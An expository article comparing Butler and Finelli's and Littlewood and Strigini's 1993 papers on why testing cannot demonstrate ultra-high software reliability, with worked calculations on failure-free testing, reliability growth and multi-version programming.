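# Two 1993 Papers on the Limits of Software Testing: Littlewood and Strigini Compared with Butler and Finelli

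## The one-in-a-billion requirement and the origins of the two papers

Software reliability engineering uses test results and other evidence to estimate how often a program will fail in use. Its methods work well for programs that may fail once in some hundreds or thousands of hours, but a few programs must be far more reliable. Under guidance for civil airliners, for example, a failure condition that could destroy the aircraft should occur less than once in a billion hours of flight, or 10^-9 per hour. In 1993 two pairs of researchers argued, in separate papers, that no feasible amount of testing can show that software meets a requirement like this one. Butler and Finelli, at a NASA laboratory, published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* in January. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), working in London and Pisa, published *Validation of Ultra-High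 Dependability for Software-based Systems* in November.

Both papers distinguish between writing a reliable program and knowing that it is reliable. A team may well write a program that never fails, but it is hard to confirm this before people's lives depend on it. Littlewood and Strigini call the levels of dependability they discuss "ultra-high" and set no exact boundary. Butler and Finelli define "ultrareliability" as fewer than 10^-7 failures per hour.

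### How a program that never wears out can have a failure rate

A failure rate is easy to understand for a machine part, because parts wear out or corrode. Software, which does not physically degrade, fails because of design faults, which are mistakes in the specification, design or code. These faults are present from the start, and each one causes a failure whenever the right circumstances occur. Butler and Finelli concede that in this sense software reliability is "meaningless", since a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification.

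The randomness in software failures comes from the inputs. A flight-control program receives sensor readings and pilot commands that nobody can predict in detail, and a fault may cause no failure for years until a particular combination occurs. In *An Experiment in Software Reliability*, Dunham and Lauterbach (1988) give the example of the Space Shuttle's first well-publicised bug, which had been in the software all along but appeared at a random moment. They quote an engineer's description of it as "very small, very improbable, very intricate, and a very old mistake".

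Butler and Finelli turn this into a simple model. Suppose that each input has the same small probability p of making the program fail, and that the program handles K inputs an hour. The chance of getting through t hours without a failure is then (1 − p)^(Kt). When p is small and the number of inputs is large, this is very nearly

P(no failure in t hours) = e^(-λt), where λ = Kp.

The failure rate, λ, is the expected number of failures per hour, and 1/λ is the mean time to failure. A program with a rate of one failure per thousand hours has a 37 per cent chance of running for a thousand hours without failing, because e^(-1) is about 0.37. A controller that reads its inputs ten times a second executes 36,000 times an hour. To achieve a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour, it can fail on at most about one execution in 36 trillion.

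The model is crude. It assumes that p stays constant during a flight, which works in the tester's favour, because estimating p separately for every moment would take more testing. It also treats successive inputs as independent draws. Both 1993 papers build on Miller's 1988 report, *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, either directly or through a later chapter by Miller. The report had warned that assuming independence may suit programs that process jobs in batches but not real-time control. An aircraft's altitude now, for example, is close to its altitude a tenth of a second ago. Littlewood and Strigini avoid this problem by assuming a constant failure rate per hour instead of modelling single inputs. They also consider only the first failure, so they need not ask whether one fault hides another.

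A failure rate per hour suits a system that is in control all the time. It makes little sense for a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, which may sit idle for years and then have to work once. For such systems engineers use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when it is needed. Littlewood and Strigini add that the choice of measure takes judgement even in aviation. Dangerous flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, they write, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour.

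Any measure of reliability describes a program in a particular setting. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another because the two sites exercise different parts of it. Predicting reliability in service from tests therefore requires representative testing, in which inputs occur with the same frequencies as in real use. A rough match is enough at modest levels of reliability, but not at 10^-9, where a situation that the testers left out because it arises once in ten million hours could by itself produce a failure rate a hundred times the limit. Miller had warned in an earlier report to NASA, *Software Reliability Models for Fault-Tolerant Avionics Computers and Related Topics*, that even huge samples would usually fall short, because previously negligible factors become crucial.

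### Where the figure comes from

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from aircraft certification and predates the concern about software. In 1982 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an advisory circular on system design that used 10^-9 to characterise an "extremely improbable" event. The International Federation of Airworthiness sets out the usual derivation. The objective is less than one accident in ten million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together, which is 10^-7 per hour. If a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and the allowance is divided equally among them, each gets 10^-9 per hour.

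A hundred is a round guess, and the equal shares are a convenience, so the figure has no great precision. Its order of magnitude is easier to defend. Miller's 1988 report does so with a rough calculation about a fleet, and Littlewood and Strigini use the same example, crediting a chapter that Miller published in 1989. An aircraft with a thirty-year life flies on about 10,000 days, for at most ten hours a day, and so accumulates at most 10^5 hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft accumulates 10^8. At 10^-9 failures per hour the expected number of failures over the life of the fleet is

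10^8 × 10^-9 = 0.1.

The chance of no failure is e^(-0.1), or about 0.90, so the chance of at least one is about 0.1. Littlewood and Strigini consider the one-in-a-billion requirement not unreasonable, given that the system is likely to be one of many on the aircraft. The same arithmetic supports their view. With a hundred such systems, each just meeting its limit, the fleet could expect ten catastrophes in thirty years. If the limit for each system were 10^-7 instead, the fleet could expect ten from each system over the same period.

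Other fields have set similar requirements. Littlewood and Strigini mention an American air traffic control computer that could be out of service for no more than three seconds a year, and a processor for urban trains with a required failure rate below 10^-12 per hour. In aviation, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the 1988 edition of the circular that Littlewood and Strigini cite, still relates the permitted probability of a failure condition to its severity.

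Butler and Finelli take the requirement as given. They set it at a failure probability between 10^-7 and 10^-9 for missions of one to ten hours, and their main worked example uses 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission. That is 10^-10 per hour, ten times stricter than the figure in the fleet calculation, a difference that matters when comparing the two papers' numbers.

The airliner figure, however, excluded software faults, according to Littlewood and Strigini. DO-178A, the industry guidance on airborne software that the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics issued in 1985, gave no numerical target. It explained that its drafters had examined the techniques for estimating how likely errors are to remain after verification, and had found none trustworthy enough for the purpose. Miller quotes this passage, and so do Littlewood and Strigini. As they read it, regulators want a very low failure probability,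 know that nobody can demonstrate it, and so accept "some other, insufficient method of certification". They think the exemption is indefensible, because if the requirement comes from an analysis of the risk to the whole aircraft, it has to cover every cause of failure, including design faults.

They do not think going back to hardware is the answer. Methods for predicting hardware reliability deal with parts that break and ignore design mistakes. A purely electronic system that did everything a modern flight-control program does would be about as complex, and its designers would have as much room for error.

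### Four authors and their dates

Ricky Butler and George Finelli worked at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. Langley had spent much of the 1980s looking for what Dunham and Lauterbach, who worked under a Langley contract, describe as a credible method for predicting operational reliability, a goal that Butler and Finelli's paper calls infeasible. Dunham and Lauterbach report that one Langley branch had adopted an informal limit on the probability of system failure in a ten-hour flight, and that no known software had been validated to that limit. To measure how often each fault caused a failure, contractors in this programme tested small programs for a radar-tracking problem, repaired them fault by fault, then returned to the unrepaired version and began again with new inputs. Butler and Finelli took the data for their calculations from an early experiment in the series.

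Bev Littlewood, of the Centre for Software Reliability at City University in London, approached software reliability through statistics and had been publishing since at least 1981 on reliability growth models, which predict a program's reliability from the record of failures found and fixed. Lorenzo Strigini was then at a research institute in Pisa and later joined Littlewood in London, where they continued to study what evidence can support a claim about critical software.

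Their paper took a long time to reach print. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after twenty years, say that they submitted it in 1990 and that the airliner requirement set off the discussions behind it. The paper's acknowledgements mention a workshop on the topic at Orsay, near Paris, in October 1990, which formed part of a European research project on dependable computing. *Communications of the ACM* published the paper in November 1993. The authors evidently went on revising in the meantime, since their reference list includes a draft of the next airborne software standard, DO-178B, dated July 1992. (The 2011 article names DO-178B as the approach that had failed to inspire confidence. In 1990 the standing document was still DO-178A.)

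The NASA paper reached print faster. Butler and Finelli (1991) presented the first version, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, at a conference in New Orleans on 4–6 December 1991. *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* published the journal version in January 1993, with added calculations for programs that handle many inputs a second. The 2011 article places the NASA submission "two years later" than the London one, which can only refer to the journal paper. The conference version already contained the main argument and was presented little more than a year after the Orsay workshop. Littlewood and Strigini were therefore the first to submit and the last to be published, so the order of publication does not reliably show who had which ideas first.

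### What both papers inherited

Neither paper cites the other, but their reference lists overlap a good deal. Both cite John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently, though they cite different 1986 articles on it. Both also cite a 1986 article on comparing reliability predictions that Littlewood wrote with two colleagues. Most importantly, both cite Douglas Miller, a specialist in probability models at George Washington University.

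Miller's report already contains much of the basic structure of the 1993 arguments. Besides the fleet calculation, Miller shows that confidence in a failure rate of 10^-9 requires more than a billion hours of testing without a failure. He also tries a Bayesian analysis, in which an assessor combines a prior belief with the test results, and finds that this helps only an assessor who was already almost convinced. He then breaks down the failure probability of three programs that vote on their output, a step that Butler and Finelli acknowledge adapting. Miller was more cautious in his conclusion than the later authors. He grants that it is hard to prove anything impossible, and says only that "the evidence suggests" a formal statistical verification will be impossible for various safety-critical systems. He adds that engineers have built things, such as bridges, that turned out to be ultrareliable.

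Littlewood had published a similar conclusion by 1989, in a paper called "Predicting software reliability" in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*. After surveying the leading growth models, he called them "useless in the face of such ultra-high reliability requirements". He then made the point central to both 1993 papers, that even if a system had somehow achieved such reliability, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time". Butler and Finelli quote both sentences, as they had in their conference version. They were therefore citing Littlewood in support of their own view while a longer statement of his, written with Strigini, was still awaiting publication.

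Miller first gave the 1988 report as a talk in Chicago in August 1986, and the newsletter of Littlewood's centre in London printed it that December, two years before NASA issued it. Miller's report on the NASA grant that ran from 1981 to 1987 lists twenty research papers, and Littlewood is an author of eleven. The 1988 report credits Littlewood with one of its observations about testing time, and its last page lists George Finelli as NASA's technical monitor for the work. According to Miller's *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, Littlewood and Miller edited a special journal issue together in 1991. The issue included the article by Peter Keiller and Miller that Butler and Finelli quote alongside Littlewood.

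Miller thus had documented ties to both teams, to Littlewood as a co-author and to Finelli as the monitor of a grant. Nothing comparable connects the two teams directly. Butler and Finelli thank a colleague, Alan White, and their referees; Littlewood and Strigini thank their project partners and the computer scientist John Rushby. It is unclear from these papers whether either team had seen the other's manuscript, but their agreement is not fully independent. This does not affect the arithmetic, which would hold if only one team had done it. On matters of judgement, such as what else besides testing might justify confidence, their agreement counts for somewhat less than two separate opinions would.

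## How much running time each paper says is needed

Butler and Finelli calculate how long a tester would have to wait to see a very reliable program fail, while Littlewood and Strigini calculate what an assessor can justifiably believe about a program that has not failed yet. Both calculations assume a constant failure rate, an assumption that later critics disputed.

### Waiting for failures

Butler and Finelli begin with life testing, the traditional way of measuring the reliability of a manufactured product. The tester runs n copies under operating conditions, replaces any copy that fails, and stops at the r-th failure. Copies of a program all contain the same faults, but each receives its own stream of inputs, so ten copies gather experience ten times as fast as one. If the mean time to failure of a single copy is μ, the expected length of the test is

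D = μ × r/n.

Butler and Finelli's target is a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission, which makes the mean time to failure, μ, about 10^10 hours. A single copy of the software would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With ten copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average, and with 10,000 copies, 114 years. Butler and Finelli treat ten copies as the practical limit because the fault-tolerant computers that run such software are very expensive. The average wait is also about 114,000 years for one copy that just meets the more familiar target of 10^-9 per hour, because its mean time to failure is 10^9 hours.

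Stopping at the first failure gives the shortest test but an unreliable one. In an appendix, Butler and Finelli consider a tester who must distinguish a system that meets the target from one that is ten times worse, with a 5 per cent risk of rejecting the good system. If the test stops at the first failure, the tester will accept the bad system more than half the time. Cutting the risk of accepting the bad system to about 1 per cent means testing until the third failure, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

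This is the average for a system that only just meets the target. A better system would take longer to fail three times, and a perfect one would never fail, so the test would never end. The tester could stop sooner, because under Butler and Finelli's criterion a system passes if the copies accumulate 8.18 × 10^9 hours before the third failure. With 10,000 copies, that would take about 93 years, which is still impractical. Butler and Finelli do not mention this shortcut.

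### A test with no failures

Littlewood and Wright (1997) explain in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that developers of safety-critical software commonly have to remove every known fault. The final test is therefore a fixed period that the program must complete without failing. Littlewood and Strigini analysed this case in 1993 and called a test without failures the "best news" that testing alone can give.

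They treat the failure rate λ as unknown and describe the assessor's prior belief about it with a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two positive parameters, a and b. Loosely, the prior is worth as much as having already seen a failures in b hours, and the expected rate is a/b. If the program then fails x times in t0 hours, the parameters become a + x and b + t0. When x is zero, the probability that the program will run for another t hours without failing is

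R(t) = ((b + t0)/(b + t0 + t))^a.

Everything now depends on a and b. Littlewood and Strigini first try an assessor who knows nothing. The obvious choice is to make both parameters almost zero, but with no failures in the data this produces a distribution whose total probability is infinite, so it yields no predictions. They use a flat prior instead, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, and the formula reduces to

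R(t) = t0/(t0 + t).

When t equals t0, the probability of running without failure is one half. A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand, and an assessor who wants even odds of 10^9 hours without failure must first see 10^9 hours without one. For the chance of failure in the next ten hours to be 10^-9, t0 must be about 10^10 hours, which matches the mean time to failure in Butler and Finelli's example.

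Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is rather unrealistic, since assessors usually know something about how a program was written. They therefore ask what an assessor must have believed beforehand to conclude, after 10^3 hours of testing without failure, that a program meets a required median time to failure of 10^6 hours. One prior that works has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. An assessor with that prior already gave the program a probability of 0.458 of surviving a million hours, and the test raised this only to 0.5. With a = 0.50, the prior probability is 0.499. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that to believe in such a system after such a short test, "we must initially believe" in it.

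The value 0.458 is specific to their example and is not a minimum. By the definition of conditional probability, an assessor who ends at one half must have started by thinking the program half as likely to survive both the test and the following million hours as to survive the test alone. An assessor who was almost sure that the program would pass the test must therefore have started close to one half. One who thought it as likely as not to fail within the first thousand hours could have started at a quarter. But that would be an odd opinion of a program that people were about to use in an aircraft, so the conclusion holds for the cases that matter.

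### One requirement, both methods

Neither 1993 paper applies both methods to the same requirement, so the calculation here is new. It shows how long a test must run without a failure for an assessor to have 95 per cent confidence that the program fails less than once in 10^9 hours.

The frequentist calculation starts from the highest failure rate that the assessor will accept. A program with a failure rate of exactly λ = 10^-9 per hour would run for t0 hours without failing with probability e^(-λt0). The test has to be long enough to bring this probability down to 0.05. NASA (2023) gives the same rule in workshop slides on electronic parts. After a test with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is −ln α divided by the total hours of testing, with α = 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence.

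A Bayesian with the flat prior takes a different route. After t0 hours without a failure, the probability that the true rate is below λ is 1 − e^(-λt0), and the assessor wants this to be 0.95. The equation is the same one, and so is the answer:

t0 = −ln(0.05)/10^-9 ≈ 3 × 10^9 hours.

One copy would need to run for about 342,000 years, and ten copies for about 34,000. Littlewood and Strigini ask for even odds, which is a weaker demand and takes a third as long. In the same terms, 10^9 hours without a failure give 63 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 10^-9 per hour.

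Littlewood and Wright prove that the match is also exact at other rates and confidence levels. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) turn it into a rule of thumb: to support a failure rate of 10^-x per hour, a program needs 3 × 10^x hours without failure for 95 per cent confidence and 4.6 × 10^x for 99 per cent. They refer readers to Butler and Finelli for a frequentist derivation, but the test in that paper stops at a chosen number of failures and does not cover the case of no failures.

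The two schools therefore agree on the length of the test but disagree about what the 95 per cent means. To a frequentist, it means that if many assessors calculated limits in this way, 95 per cent of the limits would lie above the true rate. To a Bayesian, it is the probability that this particular program meets the requirement. Littlewood and Wright prefer the Bayesian version because it also leads to predictions about future service, which is what they think matters. For example, after 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, the flat prior gives a fleet a 97 per cent chance of flying 10^8 hours without one.

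The required running time is thus infeasible under both frequentist and Bayesian statistics. Littlewood and Strigini say that the two generally agree to within an order of magnitude unless the Bayesian starts with very strong beliefs, which must have a scientific foundation. A Bayesian analysis can also require more testing than a frequentist one. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, study software that acts only on demand. Under the flat prior, 4,602 demands without failure justify 99 per cent confidence that the next 46 will also be free of failure. When they keep only the probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges of reliability, and assume the worst about everything else, the requirement rises in one case to 46,861 demands.

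### Finding and fixing faults

Most testing reveals failures, and developers repair the program as they go. A reliability growth model lets them estimate the reliability of the latest version without waiting for that version to fail. Butler and Finelli ask how much time this saves.

Butler and Finelli's data come from *Software reliability* (Nagel and Skrivan, 1982), which reports an experiment Boeing ran for NASA. Nagel and Skrivan found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell in nearly a straight line as they corrected errors, and that some errors caused failures much more often than others. Langley's later experiment with radar-tracking programs showed a similar pattern. In A1, one of Nagel and Skrivan's programs, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six recorded stages. Butler and Finelli fit a line to these six points, and on that line each repair cuts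 the failure probability by a factor of about four.

At ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli's target for a ten-hour mission allows a failure probability of 2.78 × 10^-15 per input. The line falls below this value once the developers have removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug causes a failure only once in about 10^14 inputs, so a tester would need 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that must be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

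Six data points are too few to reliably predict behaviour eleven orders of magnitude away, but Butler and Finelli's argument does not depend on the prediction being right. They assume for the sake of argument that the growth model fits perfectly over that whole range, and find that it still does not help much. With one copy on test, finding the last bug in A1 would take about a third of the 1.14 million years that their simplest life test would take.

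Littlewood and Strigini use failures from a real command and control system. At intervals during testing, they applied a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure. These are four of their ten rows, with times in the same unit of execution time:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
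| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Between the first row and the last, the test time rises almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure rises less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently seen such diminishing returns, which they attribute to the order in which faults appear. A fault that causes a failure every hundred hours will probably appear early, and removing it improves the program a good deal. A fault that causes a failure every million hours will probably stay hidden, and finding it would bring little improvement. As testing goes on, the tester waits longer for each fault and gains less from removing it. Littlewood and Strigini cite E. N. Adams's 1984 study of some large systems, in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

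Neither pair of authors could compare the two sets of data. On Butler and Finelli's line, a program's mean time to failure after a bug is removed is four times as long as that bug took to appear. In the command and control system, the mean time to failure after 130 repairs was a seventieth of the time already spent on testing. Even if the ratio of testing time to mean time to failure stopped rising at 70, reaching a mean time to failure of 10^9 hours would take 7 × 10^10 hours of testing, or eight million years. Butler and Finelli's estimate of hundreds of thousands of years is therefore the more optimistic of the two.

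Littlewood and Strigini also point out, as Butler and Finelli do not, that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could do any amount of harm. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the program for a long time without a failure, which is the failure-free test again. Littlewood and Wright calculate how much more testing is needed after a failure if the assessor assumes the repair did not improve the program. To show a rate below one failure per thousand hours with 99 per cent confidence, a program needs 4,605 hours of testing if it never fails, 6,638 if it fails once and 8,406 if it fails twice. They concede that even this calculation is not fully cautious, because it ignores the chance that a repair makes the program worse.

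### Testing faster than real time

So far the tests have run at the speed of normal operation. Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that a tester can exercise quickly. The number of inputs in a mission matters here, not the number of hours. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their ten-hour target requires the following expected test times:

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
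|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli accept that a very slow system could pass such a test in a feasible time, but they do not think this helps with the systems they care about. Digital flight control needs at least about ten inputs a second, and the tester cannot change that. Slower systems usually do more work on each input, so allowing only a tenth of a second per input is optimistic for them. The tester must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Growth models do not make testing feasible for a moderately slow system either. For a version of A1 with one input a minute, tested a thousand times faster than it would run in service, finding the last bug would still take 42 years.

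Emergency shutdown systems suit fast testing much better, since each demand on them is a separate event. Littlewood and Wright describe a nuclear reactor whose software had to have a failure rate below one in a thousand demands. All parties agreed that the operating company's simulator was representative of real demands and that they could tell whether the software had responded correctly to each one. The software had to handle 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99 per cent confidence.

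Computers have since become far cheaper, and the limit of ten copies no longer applies to tests on emulators, which are programs that imitate the target computer. If 10,000 emulators each ran a thousand times faster than real time, they would accumulate 3 × 10^9 hours in under two weeks. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible. They thought the doubt now lay in the test harness, which feeds the program its inputs, and the test oracle, which checks whether its outputs are right.

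More computing power does not remove this doubt, because extra runs will not reveal failures that the oracle does not detect or that occur only in situations the harness never generates. If an assessor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of such a flaw, the test adds no evidence in that 5 per cent of cases, however long it lasts. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore make perfect detection of failures a condition for using their table.

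Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives an example of what a harness can miss. The developers of a moderately critical program assured its assessors that they had deliberately avoided any dependence on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Anyone building a simulation from the developers' understanding would have had no reason to include a jammer.

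The oracle is particularly difficult for self-driving cars. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can override a car's planned movement. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. The assessor has to simulate what the car would have done otherwise, so the verdict depends on the simulation model. Salako and Muhammad calculate that even with correct verdicts, an assessor who tries to use the log cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion if it records failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers.

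## Multiple versions, past projects and proof, and what each paper advised

If nobody can run a program for long enough, confidence in it has to come from somewhere else. Butler and Finelli examine at length the alternative of running several versions at once. Littlewood and Strigini also consider this, along with the developers' past record, proof and gradual improvement.

### Three versions and a vote

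Multi-version software is based on a hardware technique. Engineers protect a computer against broken parts by running three processors and taking a majority vote. This works because processors with separate housings and power supplies rarely break at the same moment. Copies of one program share its faults, so three teams each write their own version from the same specification. The system then fails only when at least two versions go wrong on the same input, which is called a coincident failure.

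Butler and Finelli show why the idea is attractive. Suppose that each version fails on one run in a million, so that p = 10^-6, and runs once a second. On its own it would fail about every 280 hours. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two of them fail on the same run is about 3p^2, and over an hour's 3,600 runs this comes to

3 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 × 3,600 = 1.08 × 10^-8.

That is an ultrareliable system, and only p needs to be tested. Three million runs of each version without a failure, which would take about five weeks, would give 95 per cent confidence in p.

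Without independence, Butler and Finelli point out, the same three versions could give a failure probability anywhere from zero to about 10^-2 per hour. Their argument, adapted from Miller, starts from an exact formula. If E1, E2 and E3 are the events that each version fails on a given run, then

P(system fails) = P(E1 and E2) + P(E1 and E3) + P(E2 and E3) − 2P(E1 and E2 and E3).

Miller splits each joint probability into a product and a remainder. For the first pair,

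P(E1 and E2) = P(E1)P(E2) + [P(E1 and E2) − P(E1)P(E2)].

Testers can estimate the product of two versions' failure probabilities by testing each version separately. The remainder of the probability that both fail together is zero if the versions fail independently. If they do not, it adds directly to the system's failure probability. To meet a limit of 10^-9 per hour at one run a second, each pair of versions must fail together on fewer than about three runs in 10 trillion. Measuring a rate that low takes as long as testing the whole system as a single program, which was the original problem.

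A long test without a coincident failure also does not show that the versions are independent. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails with probability 10^-5 per hour, so independence would give the system a failure probability of 3 × 10^-10. If coincident failures actually occurred at 10^-7 per hour, each version would fail about nine times in 100 years (876,000 hours) of testing, but the expected number of coincident failures would be only 0.088, and the chance of seeing none would be about 92 per cent. A tester who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure probability by a factor of more than 300.

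Butler and Finelli concede that they have not proved the problem insoluble, since someone might find a way to rewrite the formula using only quantities that moderate testing can measure. They doubt that a general model of coincident failures could do this, because the mistakes come from human reasoning and no physical law predicts how often two people will make the same one. The model would have to come from experiments, and checking it at very low failure rates would mean testing many sets of programs for over 100,000 years each.

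### The experiment with 27 programs

Experiments can still show that independence fails at ordinary levels of reliability. Knight and Leveson report the best-known one in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to one specification for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

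Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs two or more programs failed together, and on two of those inputs eight did. If the programs had failed independently, then given their individual failure rates there would have been only about 126 such inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, which required a difference of 2.33 standard deviations from the prediction; the actual difference was 100.

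About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the student with the most real-time programming experience made several of these.

Knight and Leveson's result concerned one application and programs of at most about a thousand lines, and they cautioned that it did not show multi-version programming to be useless. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) stress a finding from the same data that critics of the technique often leave out. Voting systems made from three of the 27 programs were, on average, ten times as reliable as single programs. But reliability varied widely, and some of the three-version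 systems were worse than some of the single programs, so an engineer certifying one particular system cannot rely on the average.

Butler and Finelli, by contrast, argue that experiments can refute a model of coincident failures but cannot confirm one for ultrareliable systems. An experiment provides evidence about independence only if coincident failures happen often enough to observe, and a system in which they happen that often is not ultrareliable.

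### Why separate teams fail together

Butler and Finelli treat independence as an assumption that nobody can justify. Littlewood and Miller had gone further in a 1989 article, where they gave a reason to expect the assumption to be false. They extended a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x when its team is chosen at random. An input with a high θ is one that many teams get wrong. If two teams work entirely separately, the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)^2. In service nobody knows which input will come next, so the probability has to be averaged over all of them:

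P(both fail) = E[θ^2] = (E[θ])^2 + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second, the variance of θ, is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 99 per cent of inputs never cause a failure and that each team's program has a one-in-ten chance of failing on each of the rest. An average program then fails on one input in a thousand. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. They actually do so on one in ten thousand, because both programs fail only on the same small set of hard inputs.

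Keeping the teams apart cannot remove this effect. Littlewood and Miller considered teams that must also use different methods, so that inputs hard for one team may be easy for the other. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so two such versions could in principle fail together less often than independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming this for a real system.

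Littlewood and Strigini use the 1989 result and agree with Butler and Finelli that measuring the dependence directly leads back to the original testing problem. They also rule out estimating it from earlier projects, because past success in keeping versions different does not make success nearly certain next time.

For a long time, cost was another obstacle to N-version programming. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), large language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun to experiment with many versions again. Lower cost does not remove the variance term, so a developer would still have to find out how often the versions fail together.

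### Past projects, proof and small steps

Some complex products have turned out to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned this from the service record of many copies. Littlewood and Strigini ask what could justify confidence in such reliability before a product enters service, a question that Butler and Finelli largely leave aside.

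A company might argue that its method has always worked. Littlewood and Strigini treat each project as an independent trial with the same unknown probability of success, where success means that the product met its ultra-high requirement. If the assessor begins with no opinion about that probability, then after n successes in n projects the probability that the next one succeeds is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

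If ten out of ten past products succeeded, the probability that the new one will too is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent would take 98 successes out of 98.

Even this is generous, because the formula assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no measure of similarity for software. They ask, for instance, how similar an automatic landing system is to a fly-by-wire system. There is also little evidence that past products succeeded in the required sense, since showing that for even one of them would require the same evidence that is missing.

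A mathematical proof can establish, without sampling, that a program matches its formal specification for every possible input. Littlewood and Strigini saw two difficulties. The first is that the proof may contain a mistake, and an assessor who learns of one still knows nothing about how often the program fails. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. The second, more basic difficulty is that a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. A bridge designer allows for such errors by making the bridge stronger than the calculations require, but software has no clear equivalent. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but wrote that in 1993 it could not yet do so for any problem.

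Engineers also build trust by changing a successful design a little at a time and leaving each new model in service long enough to gather a record. This can go wrong even in mechanical structures, where strengthening one part may shift the strain to another. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large software systems reach a point where the next repair is as likely to do harm as good. They consider the approach convincing only where the parts interact in simple ways, for example where separate hardware keeps a fault in one function from spreading to another.

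An assessor may have several kinds of evidence. In Bayesian terms, the belief justified by the company's record becomes the prior belief for the test of the new product. Littlewood and Strigini say that combining the evidence helps, but not dramatically. For example, after ten successful projects the assessor still sees a one-in-twelve chance that the new program is not good enough. Suppose that such a program would fail once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times too often for an airliner. It would still have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a thousand-hour test, so passing the test reduces the assessor's doubt only from 8.33 to 8.26 per cent.

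### The advice in the two papers

Butler and Finelli describe the situation as "a terrible bind". Society can either lower the reliability requirement to a level that tests can confirm or give up measuring reliability by experiment, and they find neither option appealing. They reject the widespread view that validating software must be a statistical exercise, and they expect major disasters to become more frequent unless design and verification methods change a great deal. But they do not say which methods should replace the old ones. Experiments cannot show whether formal verification produces better ultrareliable software than multiple versions do, so the choice has to rest on extrapolation or on "nonexperimental reasoning". Their argument that extrapolation is dangerous leaves only reasoning.

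Aviation had in effect already taken the second option with DO-178A, which set no numerical target, and Littlewood and Strigini cite the draft of DO-178B as continuing that approach. Both documents prescribe good practice and documentation, but Littlewood and Strigini think these fall far short of the assurance needed. They acknowledge that certifiers had long ignored design mistakes in hardware too. That was sometimes reasonable because the hardware designs were simple enough to be almost certainly correct, which is no longer true of complex software.

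Littlewood and Strigini also consider a defence of the guidelines, which is that a requirement too strict for anyone to use in accepting or rejecting a product might be more useful in future lawsuits than in protecting current passengers. They reply that if the software's share is unproven, the safety of the whole system is unproven too. Assessors should at least work out how the overall risk changes if the software is worse than they hope.

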